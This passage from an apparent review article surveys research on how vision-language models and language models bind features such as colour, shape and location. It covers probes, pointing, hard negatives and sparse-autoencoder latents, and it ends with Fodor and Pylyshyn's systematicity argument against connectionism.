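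Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced where five models get their information about location. Most of it comes from the vision encoder, and the language model adds a weaker version of its own. They trained probes to read an object's place in a row from the regions it covers. The probes also worked on the empty background near each object, so the index belongs to a part of the image, not just to the object in it. Strengthening this information across the whole image corrected up to 55 per cent of the models' errors about spatial relations in photographs. Unlike Assouel and colleagues' replacement, this doesn't require knowing the answer, although the figure doesn't count any right answers that the change may have made wrong. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning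 in Vision Language Models*, found that models also add location indices to the activations of the words that name objects, and that changing these indices changes what the models report.

### Which patches belong to one object?

A location index is simple to use when every object is a small shape on a plain background. But a car in a photograph covers many regions, and the network has to recognise that they belong together. A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and represents each with its own vector. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the vectors of two patches whether both belong to the same object.

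A linear probe can't do this in general. If it gives patches from objects A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), then s(A) + s(A) and s(B) + s(B) must both exceed the threshold, while s(A) + s(B) must stay below it. But the first two sums add up to exactly twice the third. The most successful probe instead multiplied features of one patch by features of the other:

score = xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b

Here x and y are the vectors for the two patches, W₁ and W₂ are matrices learnt by the probe, and b is a constant. Attention also compares two vectors by multiplying them, so a transformer could use this information directly.

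The probe was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs in DINOv2-Large, a model trained on images without labels. Always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6 per cent, so the probe removed about two thirds of that baseline's errors. It reached 82.9 per cent for CLIP, but only 76.3 per cent for MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. How well a transformer represents objects therefore depends on its training, not just its architecture.

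Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on an image with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat. The middle layers distinguished the cars from one another, while later layers increasingly grouped them together. When the researchers took the part of the activations that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches, the overlap between a system's outlines of individual objects and the real objects (the IoU) fell from 0.35 to 0.28. The overlap for outlines of whole classes, such as all cars together, also fell, from 0.44 to 0.39, so this part of the activations probably contains more than information about which patches belong to the same object.

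The average accuracy also hides a weakness. Two random patches from the same object are often close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of linking two patches of one object depends on the distance d between them:

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On one set of photographs, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. λ was about 5.5 patches and c was 0.43, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches. In a different test, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches and 61.6 per cent for objects of 64 or more.

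The information that remains at long distances seems to reflect the kind of object. Singal found that, even at equal distances, the probe was about 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A simpler comparison of patch similarity showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The difficulty of separating objects of the same class may help explain why vision-language models mix up several cars in one photograph, although Singal did not test such models.

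### One object at a time

People make fewer illusory conjunctions when they can attend to each item in turn. Vision-language models can do something similar by writing down the coordinates of each object before they answer. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* investigates whether this prevents binding errors, and why.

Qwen2.5-VL represents coloured letters more compositionally than conjunctively. The same was true of LLaVA-1.5, whose similarities correlated at 0.83 with the compositional pattern and 0.56 with the conjunctive one, and of Gemma 3 (0.62 and 0.46). In a search task, Qwen directed more attention to distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target than to those that shared neither, as would happen if it pooled evidence from everything that partly matched the target. After it was trained to point, it directed much less attention to distractors and more to the target.

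For this training, the researchers generated 2,000 scenes of 50 coloured letters. One version of Qwen learnt to answer immediately whether the target was present. The other first wrote the coordinates, shape and colour of each object, stopping when it reached the target. The tests used combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets in training. Both versions were nearly perfect when the scene contained one target. With up to 50 copies of the target, only the version that wrote out coordinates stayed accurate, although more targets should make the task easier.

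So the direct version could find a new conjunction among distractors that shared its features, but its method depended on there being only one target. For example, it could have learnt to pick the odd one out, which fails when half of the objects are targets. The researchers also suggest that it exploited regularities in the training scenes. Its failure is good evidence that it used a shortcut, but not necessarily that it confused which colour belonged to which letter.

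In a counting task, both versions trained on scenes with up to ten objects. The pointing version generalised well to scenes with 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0 per cent at larger counts. This comparison also involves more than binding, because the direct version had only learnt to answer with numbers up to ten, while the pointing version numbered the objects as it listed them and could copy the last number. A model can count all the objects without knowing their colours, as long as it can tell the objects apart.

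The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations by training other versions. Giving the direct version a longer prompt did not help. Replacing the coordinates with dots, while still numbering and describing each object, gave worse results than pointing. Writing the description before the coordinates also gave worse results. The best version wrote each object's location just before describing it, which suggests that the location helps the model select the right features.

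### Search heads

A model that writes coordinates may not attend to the objects one by one, since training rewards only the text. The researchers examined this in Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, the researchers compared the centre of its attention with the location it was writing. The two were closest in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. This effect was also strongest in layer 19, where it came from a small set of attention heads that they call search heads.

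Qwen2.5-VL has search heads too. When the researchers stopped a few of them from attending to the image, accuracy dropped sharply, but doing the same to random heads had little effect. The search heads are therefore necessary for the task as well as able to redirect it.

Other replacements showed how Molmo tracks its position in a count. Take a case where it normally lists 12 objects in order from 1 to 12. If the attention pattern for object 7 replaces the one for object 3, the model lists 1, 2, 7, 8 and so on, skipping objects 3 to 6. If the pattern for object 3 replaces the one for object 7, the model returns to object 3 once and then continues with 7. When the researchers swapped the two patterns, the model returned to the earlier object and then continued from the furthest one it had reached. They conclude that the model keeps a record of what it has counted. A marker for the furthest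 object reached would be enough to explain these results, including why the model never goes back for the objects it skipped.

Such a marker makes the search fragile, because one jump in attention can make the model miss several objects. Training Qwen to point to objects in random order made it much less sensitive to these replacements but no more accurate overall.

### From artificial scenes to photographs

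The researchers conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors in these tasks and call the result a proof of principle. In the artificial scenes, every object is fully visible and clearly separate from the others. In photographs, people can overlap or be partly outside the frame, and a model must select whether to point to a person, a hand or a glove. If it points to the wrong region or merges two people, it can describe the selected region accurately and still give the wrong answer.

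The researchers also trained models on about 21,700 real photographs with one to ten objects of a given kind. The models that pointed again generalised better to 11 to 15 objects than those that didn't, but both struggled even with the numbers they had seen in training. The difference from the results on artificial scenes suggests that finding and separating the objects is a large part of the problem, and pointing can't help with an object that the model doesn't find.

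Each model also learnt a fixed procedure for one task from examples that listed every location. A program can generate these lists for scenes it has drawn, but people have to label photographs. Other questions also require different procedures. For example, to decide whether one person is handing something to another, a model has to list the objects and then relate them. The researchers consider their training method impractical for a wide range of tasks, and suggest finding a way to reward useful pointing without supplying the steps.

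### Training on hard negatives

A simpler remedy is to change the training examples and leave the model's procedure alone. A hard negative is a wrong answer that differs from the right one in a single detail, such as a caption with two colours swapped. A model that only recognises which features are present can't reject it. Koishigarina and colleagues used such captions to train the matrix that nearly removed CLIP's errors on simple scenes, where only the match between images and captions needed fixing.

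Vision-language models that answer questions have gained less. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) trained three older models on 1,996 questions about positions, colours, counts, and parts and wholes. Each question had one right answer and two hard negatives, and training rewarded the model for scoring the right answer higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new questions of the same kinds, where guessing gives 33 per cent, and on an independent test of spatial relations, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

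| Model | Same kinds of question, before and after | Independent spatial test, before and after | Spatial test after training without spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.5, 51.1 | 57.6, 60.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.0, 59.8 | 62.8, 85.9 | 66.1 |
| Idefics2 | 52.2, 52.6 | 63.8, 69.8 | 66.1 |

LLaVA-NeXT made real progress on spatial relations. About two thirds of its large gain remained for directions that had appeared in training only as wrong answers, so the model did not just memorise which words to choose. But the gain depended mostly on spatial questions and did not extend to binding in general. On questions about an object's colour, which are closest to the red square and blue circle example, accuracy stayed at 79 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT and fell from 73 to 72 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

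Chodavarapu also asked the questions with a plain grey image in place of the photograph. For LLaVA-1.5, training raised accuracy by 5.4 points without the photograph and by only 2.6 points with it, so the model had learnt more about the wording of the questions than about the images. After training, it also answered "yes" too often. In a test of whether particular objects were present, where "yes" was the right answer to half the questions, its share of "yes" answers rose from 43 to 62 per cent on the hardest questions.

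The hard negatives may have contributed little. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3 per cent when trained on the right answers alone and 51.5 per cent when the same run included the negatives. The study doesn't compare this training with pointing, and its models and questions differ from those in the pointing experiments. But pointing changes what the model does with an image, while hard negatives only reward a better answer, which the model may reach through the wording.

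### The cost in computation

Binding vectors require little extra computation. The model adds one vector to each item during its normal processing and then uses attention, which already compares items with one another. The main constraint is space in the activations, since the vectors must be far enough apart to distinguish.

Training with hard negatives takes more computation. With two wrong answers per question, the model scores three answers instead of one, which roughly triples the work. After training, answering a question takes no longer than it would without them. The matrix for CLIP adds only one multiplication per caption.

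Pointing makes every answer slower, because the model generates text one token at a time. If the coordinates, shape and colour of an object take 30 tokens, describing 50 objects takes 1,500, whereas a direct answer takes only a few. As in von der Malsburg's timing scheme, objects are represented one after another, so the time needed grows with their number. If there is one target in a random place, the model can stop when it reaches it, on average after describing about half of the objects. If the target is absent, the model has to describe all 50 to establish that.

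## Whether there are basic features, and whether they add up

Conjunctive features, indices and pointing all presuppose that a network has simpler features to combine. If "red square" is a combination and "red" is not, something about the network should make "red" the simpler of the two. Researchers mostly look for the simplest features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the latents an SAE learns depend on its size and on how many it can use at once.

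### Latents that split

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same model. A small one had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If latents keep splitting as the SAE grows, there is no obvious reason to think any particular size shows the model's real features.

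*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. The researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, mostly for the language model GPT-2 Small, and checked whether this helped the smaller SAEs reconstruct the model's activations.

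Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in an SAE with 768 latents had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated something the smaller SAE already had, so the sum counted it twice.

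Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if they were compounds. This is a more serious problem for the idea of simplest features than the smaller SAE being incomplete, which is expected. The training objective can produce such compounds by itself. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles and are both present with strength 1. With a latent for each, the strengths total 2. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, produces the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty on total strength is lower for the compound. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE that has enough latents will therefore tend to learn nine coloured shapes, even if the model has only six features.

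To break the compounds into simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions learned by an earlier SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and expressed each latent as a sum of about four of them. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split one for the Android operating system into directions for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The new directions closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, so a large SAE often has one latent where a small SAE would use several.

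However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, and what distinguishes the two men may lie partly in the other 45 per cent. The result shows that the Einstein latent has recognisable parts, but the latent may be more than their sum.

### Latents that absorb others

The same penalty causes a less visible fault when one feature always accompanies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with a latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" should activate both on this word. But it can tilt the "short" latent halfway towards "starts with S" and leave the other latent off. The total strength again falls from 2 to 1.41, and this time the SAE needs no extra latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault absorption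 and proved that it lowers the training loss when features form such a hierarchy.

They confirmed it on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the latent for the more general feature learned to switch off whenever the specific one was present.

In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE latent that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent pointed only slightly towards "starts with S" (its cosine similarity to a linear probe for the letter was about a fifth of the main latent's), but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. When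 the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore still represented the first letter of "short", even though the SAE's "starts with S" latent was inactive.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in SAEs that were larger or used fewer latents at once. This is a serious drawback for monitoring a model with latents, since a latent can look reliable on most examples but miss others without warning.

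### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that a model could have a definite set of simplest features, or "atoms", even though SAEs behave in this way. The theory starts from the usual sum of directions and adds three assumptions. First, the activations for any input are exactly a sum of at most K out of M atoms. Second, different sums give different activations, so one can in principle read the atoms from the activations. Third, every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, at strengths that vary freely.

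From these assumptions, they proved that, among lists of directions from which features can be read in this way, the atoms are the only list of M directions that can describe every input exactly with at most K active. No such list of any size can do it with fewer than K, and a list with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K for some inputs. For example, if 20 atoms are enough for every input, a list just one direction shorter will sometimes need at least 40.

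The assumption about strengths rules out the nine coloured shapes. If "blue" has strength 2 and "square" has strength 1, a latent that points halfway between them supplies either too little blue or too much square, so a second latent has to correct it. The compounds work on their own only if colour and shape always occur in the same proportion.

Peng and colleagues explain the pressure towards atoms with an analogy. Someone who looks out of the window each day and sees a tree by a sidewalk could save effort with the word "sidewalktree". But they would then have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree" to describe a tree standing alone. That takes two words instead of one, and the vocabulary is no smaller than one containing "tree" and "sidewalk". The argument fails if trees and sidewalks never appear apart, because "sidewalktree" would then have no disadvantage.

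Real SAEs have too few latents to include every atom, and they learn from a limited selection of text. Peng and colleagues proved that such an SAE will still recover the most common atoms in its training data if it reconstructs the activations nearly as well as possible and may use K latents at once. Their result, which they call the recovery principle, covers any atom whose frequency is more than some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit. It implies that a larger SAE should keep the atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones.

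This would explain why Leask and colleagues found new information in larger SAEs, but the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms certain to appear grows only with the square root of the SAE's size. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, that number is 64 times an unknown constant. The theorem therefore predicts that some latents will persist, but not how many.

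### Do latents persist?

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a counterpart in all five larger SAEs.

The researchers counted two directions as counterparts if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This threshold is loose enough that a compound could match one of its parts, since the "blue square" direction above has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue". But they also compared when latents were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. If a third of blue things were square and blue things were rare, "blue" and "blue square" would have a correlation of about 0.58 and fail this test. By this measure, 59.7 per cent of the Gemini latents and 66.4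 per cent of the Nemotron latents persisted, so lenient matching can't explain most of the result.

SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gave an overlap of at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent, so similarities between the collections don't fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

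The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs. The next table shows how often the Gemini latent that best matched "starts with a" was active, as a percentage of the examples with each opening pair of letters.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

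Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with the features "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent for these features learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two latents, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at once as the largest ones, the general latent no longer disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few latents to be active at once.

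This also suggests a possible way to avoid absorption. Merging "short" with "starts with S" always reduces a penalty on total strength, but it has no benefit in an SAE with a fixed limit on the number of active latents, as long as the limit is high enough. However, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs with a fixed limit, so the limit has to suit the model, and nobody knows the right value in advance.

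The persistent latents are good evidence that SAEs of different sizes respond to the same structure in these embeddings. They are weaker evidence that the latents are atoms, because the SAEs all have the same training objective and might all learn the same compounds. The uniqueness theorem also requires every set of K atoms to occur together, which is impossible if one atom means that a text is entirely in French and another that it is entirely in Korean. Hierarchies like "short" and "starts with S" also violate this assumption. Peng and colleagues proved a separate result for hierarchies, but it recovers only when each feature is active, not its direction. The tests also did not use activations at individual words inside a language model, where Leask and Chanin found compounds and absorption.

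A designer who already knows which concepts matter doesn't have to search for them. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, fixed a list of concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback" and learned ten numbers for each from about 1,500 prompts for an image generator. They could then change a character's hair from brown to blond in settings where the training prompts had never included blond hair with blue eyes. The change worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though other details sometimes changed too. So concepts chosen by people can be recombined, whether or not they are the model's simplest features.

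### Is a yellow shovel still a shovel?

Even if an SAE has found sensible features, they might not stay active when their concepts are combined into a more complex one. In a purely compositional code, the features for "yellow shovel" would include those for "shovel". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) first checked that SAEs can preserve features in this way by training them on artificial activations, each a sum of known features at nearly right angles. Given two features together, a sufficiently wide SAE activated almost exactly the latents it had activated for each alone.

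They then gave real models sentences such as "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel." and compared the latents that were active on the noun. If "shovel" activates 50 latents in the first sentence and only 30 of those are still active in the second, the loss is 20/50, or 40 per cent. Across 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, the typical loss was between 20 and 60 per cent. It was higher in later layers and with more adjectives, but the first adjective made the biggest difference. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

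Some of this loss may have nothing to do with shovels. The noun follows "a" in the first sentence and "yellow" in the second, so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off. This might also explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. The SAEs for GPT-2 also always use the same number of latents, so they can't activate one for "yellow" without dropping another.

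The wider context can change which latents are active even when the meaning stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence or changing the formatting or punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, new context and formatting caused larger recurring changes than small edits to the text. The changes were also systematic. Latents chosen for their consistent response to some versions of a prompt moved in the same direction 95 per cent of the time on new versions, compared with 76 per cent for randomly chosen latents. In two of the models, 20 such latents accounted for 43 and 56 per cent of the total effect of these changes on a classifier for harmful prompts. A detector that uses latents can therefore give a different result when the same request is formatted differently.

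### Checking where the latents went

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers to look for the missing latents. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The model may therefore have used these features and stopped representing them before the layer where the researchers measured the loss. But many losses remain unexplained, and an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another.

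They also examined the numbers that the encoder computes before it sets weak latents to zero. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 per cent of these numbers were close to zero at the noun for lost latents that had been active earlier, and few were strongly negative. So in most cases the activations no longer extended far along the latent's direction, and did not extend far in the opposite direction either. Mistral 7B was an exception, with mostly negative values.

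Interference could switch off a latent if the new features overlapped negatively with it. To test this, the researchers added up to 2,000 random latent directions to the activations for the plain noun, scaled so that the added vector was as long as the original activation. That is a far larger disturbance than one would expect from an adjective. In the early and middle layers of the Gemma models, adding directions with positive strengths could switch off about as many latents as adjectives did. But adjectives caused more losses in later layers, where the random additions had less effect. Interference may therefore contribute to the losses, but it doesn't explain them all.

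Absorption is another possible cause, since a latent for the whole phrase could replace the one for the noun. Bolik and colleagues think it is not the main cause, because losses were similar in SAEs designed to reduce absorption. These "Matryoshka" SAEs have to reconstruct the activations with small subsets of their latents as well as with the full set, which encourages them to keep general latents. However, the Matryoshka SAEs were all for Gemma models and the comparison SAEs were for other models, so a difference between the models could have hidden an effect. A stronger reason to doubt that absorption is the main cause is that an SAE with 16,000 latents is unlikely to have one for yellow shovels.

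### Robins, penguins and human judgement

People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues found that language models group words into roughly the same categories as people but do not reproduce these judgements of typicality. Bolik and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAE latents, using human ratings from psychology studies of the 1970s. They measured the similarity of two words by intersection over union, which is the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for at least one.

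When the researchers used these similarities to sort words into categories, the latents did no better overall than the model's activations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.43 with activations and 0.30 with latents. In some of the larger Gemma models, the latents did slightly better. Neither method captured how typical a word is of its category. For most categories, the correlation between human typicality ratings and a word's similarity to its category name varied around zero.

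Counting shared latents ignores their strength, so it might miss a difference between robins and penguins that lies only in how strong "bird" is. But comparing activations takes strength into account and also fails, so the SAE alone doesn't explain the poor match with human typicality. In most of the models, latent overlap agreed much better with the model's own similarities than with people's judgements.

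### Do the effects of features add up?

SAE latents are designed to add up to an approximation of the model's activations, but their effects on the model's output may not add up, because later layers are not linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, use an "additivity residual" to measure how far these effects are from adding up. They remove different subsets of a prompt's active latents, record how the output changes, and fit those changes as a sum of separate effects, one for each latent removed. The residual is the share of the variation in the output changes that the best fit does not explain.

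Take the features "Texas" and "say a capital" from the Dallas example. Suppose the model's preference for "Austin" is 0 with neither, 2 with "Texas" alone, 1 with "say a capital" alone and 4 with both. If the effects simply added, the last number would be 3, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The best additive fit gives −0.25, 2.25, 1.25 and 3.75, which is wrong by 0.25 each time. The mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the four preferences is 2.1875, so the residual is

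0.0625/2.1875 ≈ 0.029.

A noticeable interaction can therefore leave only a small residual. An additive model explains 97 per cent of the variation here, but someone who measured each feature alone and added the results would predict 3 instead of 4. Even a pure conjunction, where the preference is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, has a residual of only 1/3.

Ma and colleagues studied six tasks in three models, for 18 settings. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest latents and tested 384 random subsets of them, leaving everything else in the activations unchanged. They fitted the additive model on 256 subsets and tested it on the other 128. They then repeated the test with 16 random mixtures of the same contributions, chosen to have the same total and cover the same directions. Each cell of the table gives the median residual for the latents, then for the mixtures.

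| Task | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 0.041, 0.083 | 0.023, 0.058 | 0.059, 0.166 |
| Matching verb to subject | 0.033, 0.076 | 0.022, 0.120 | 0.019, 0.070 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.039, 0.081 | 0.024, 0.141 | 0.109, 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056, 0.094 | 0.055, 0.133 | 0.080, 0.138 |
| Naming an indirect object | 0.021, 0.024 | 0.016, 0.038 | 0.049, 0.079 |
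| Comparing numbers | 0.022, 0.032 | 0.065, 0.066 | 0.063, 0.178 |

The latents had a lower residual than the mixtures in every setting, although two were close to ties. The later layers and the total contribution were the same for both, so the difference must come from how one divides the activations into parts. This suggests that SAE latents are better units than arbitrary directions, but the advantage might partly reflect a few dominant latents. If only one of the 16 latents mattered, it would be either present or absent, and an additive model could fit those two cases perfectly no matter how non-linear the later layers were. Mixing would spread that latent's effect over 16 parts, which would then interact.

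Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The test subset predicted to be best fell short of the true best by an average of 2.7 per cent of the range under the additive model, and 0.5 per cent under the model with pairs. Adding terms for the same number of randomly chosen triples helped less, so pairs capture much of what the additive model misses.

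Effects were usually closer to additive in later layers. For Mistral on the name task, the residual fell from 0.18 in layer 8 to 0.02 in layer 24. The residual for random mixtures also fell in most cases, probably because fewer non-linear steps remain after a later layer. Smaller changes to the activations also tended to have more additive effects. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

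Addition worked much worse for steering, where researchers add directions to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive residual was 0.64, and including terms for pairs of directions reduced it to 0.39. The directions act at 16 different layers, so each one can change the activations that later ones modify. Researchers therefore can't safely predict the combined effect of steering directions from tests of each one alone.

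### Stable sums and changing parts

The effects of latents can add up almost perfectly within each text even if the latents change from one text to the next. Suppose latents A, B and C raise the score of some next word by 3, 2 and 1 after "shovel", while A, D and E raise it by 3, 1 and 2 after "yellow shovel". The effects add up exactly to 6 in both cases, although D and E have replaced B and C. Ma and colleagues choose the 16 latents separately for each prompt and keep them fixed during the test, so their residual doesn't measure such a change. A low residual lets a researcher predict the effect of removing latents from one text, but not which latents will be active in another.

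A missing latent doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the feature. For "short", a probe and the effect of switching off the absorbing latent showed that the feature was still there. A similar test could settle the case of the yellow shovel: train a linear probe to recognise "shovel" from the activations for plain shovels, then try it on yellow ones. If it still worked, the information would be present in the activations and only the SAE's description would have changed. The near-zero readings that Bolik and colleagues found don't settle this, because the directions also came from the SAE. A latent might represent a mixture of "shovel" and "follows an article", and it could stop activating when only the second part is missing.

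Other evidence suggests that researchers should check the activations before attributing a failure to the model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did not outperform classifiers that used the model's activations directly. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it can lose information but can't add any. The review concludes that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones.

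This problem affects the additivity residual less, because Ma and colleagues left in place the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When they kept all 16 latents, the model behaved exactly as usual. But the residual was higher for random mixtures, which shows that it still depends on the SAE's directions. It therefore describes a model together with one way of dividing up its activations.

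## The debate over compositionality

In an additive model of SAE latents, each latent has the same effect whatever else is active. Philosophers and linguists make a similar assumption about words. According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the parts fit together. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ in meaning because they arrange the same words differently.

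According to *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the principle and named it after the logician Gottlob Frege, who is often credited with it but never stated it himself. Some philosophers treat the principle as a claim about meaning itself, while others treat it as a psychological claim that people work out what a new sentence means by combining the meanings of its words. The debate about neural networks concerns the psychological claim.

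By itself, the principle of compositionality excludes very little. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, any assignment of meanings to sentences can be presented as compositional if word meanings can be abstract enough. For example, the meaning of "pull" could be a table of what the word contributes next to every other word, with a special entry for "strings". The meaning of the idiom "pull strings" would then follow from its parts, but only because the table already included it.

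Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used a stronger version of compositionality, in which a word makes roughly the same contribution to the meaning of every expression that contains it. This version can be checked against examples. A brown cow is brown and a cow, and a red square is red and a square. The idiom "kicked the bucket" is an exception, because knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand it.

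Compositionality would explain two other properties of thought and language, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to understand or produce an unlimited number of expressions. Systematicity means that someone who can think one thought can usually also think its recombinations. A system that knows only the words "John", "Mary" and "loves", and understands all four sentences of the form "X loves Y", is systematic but not productive. A system that understands "very good", "very very good" and so on without limit, but doesn't understand "very bad" even though it knows the word "bad", is productive but not systematic.

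Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that human thought is productive, but they knew that their opponents could deny it, since nobody understands more than a finite number of sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had pointed out that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other sentences with clauses inside clauses are easy, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". People also do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than by knowledge of the language. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn based their main argument on systematicity, because it doesn't depend on any claim about infinity.

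### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

They directed the argument at connectionism, the view that one can explain thought as the activity of networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. It has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This regularity needs an explanation, because it is too general to be an accident.
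3. Structured symbols with reusable constituents explain it. Both thoughts contain the same symbols for John, the girl and loving, in different arrangements.
4. A neural network either lacks such constituents, in which case it can't explain systematicity, or has them, in which case it merely implements a system of structured symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks offer no alternative theory of thought, although they might describe the hardware on which thought runs. Fodor called a mental system of structured symbols a "language of thought", and theories that rely on one are known as "classical".

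Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined learning a language from a phrase book to show what thought would be like without systematicity. A traveller could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn expected that animals don't either. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

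Fodor and Pylyshyn considered whether a network could represent beliefs using only features. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested features that represent a thing in a particular role, such as "John as agent". Fodor and Pylyshyn applied this idea to the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Its features are "John as agent", "Bill as agent", "Mary as patient", "Sally as patient", "loves" and "hates". The same six features also fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", as well as two beliefs in which John hates and Bill loves. If all four beliefs are equally likely, the features leave two bits of uncertainty about which one is represented.

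More specific features, such as "John as the agent of loving Mary", remove the ambiguity, but the network then needs about as many features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

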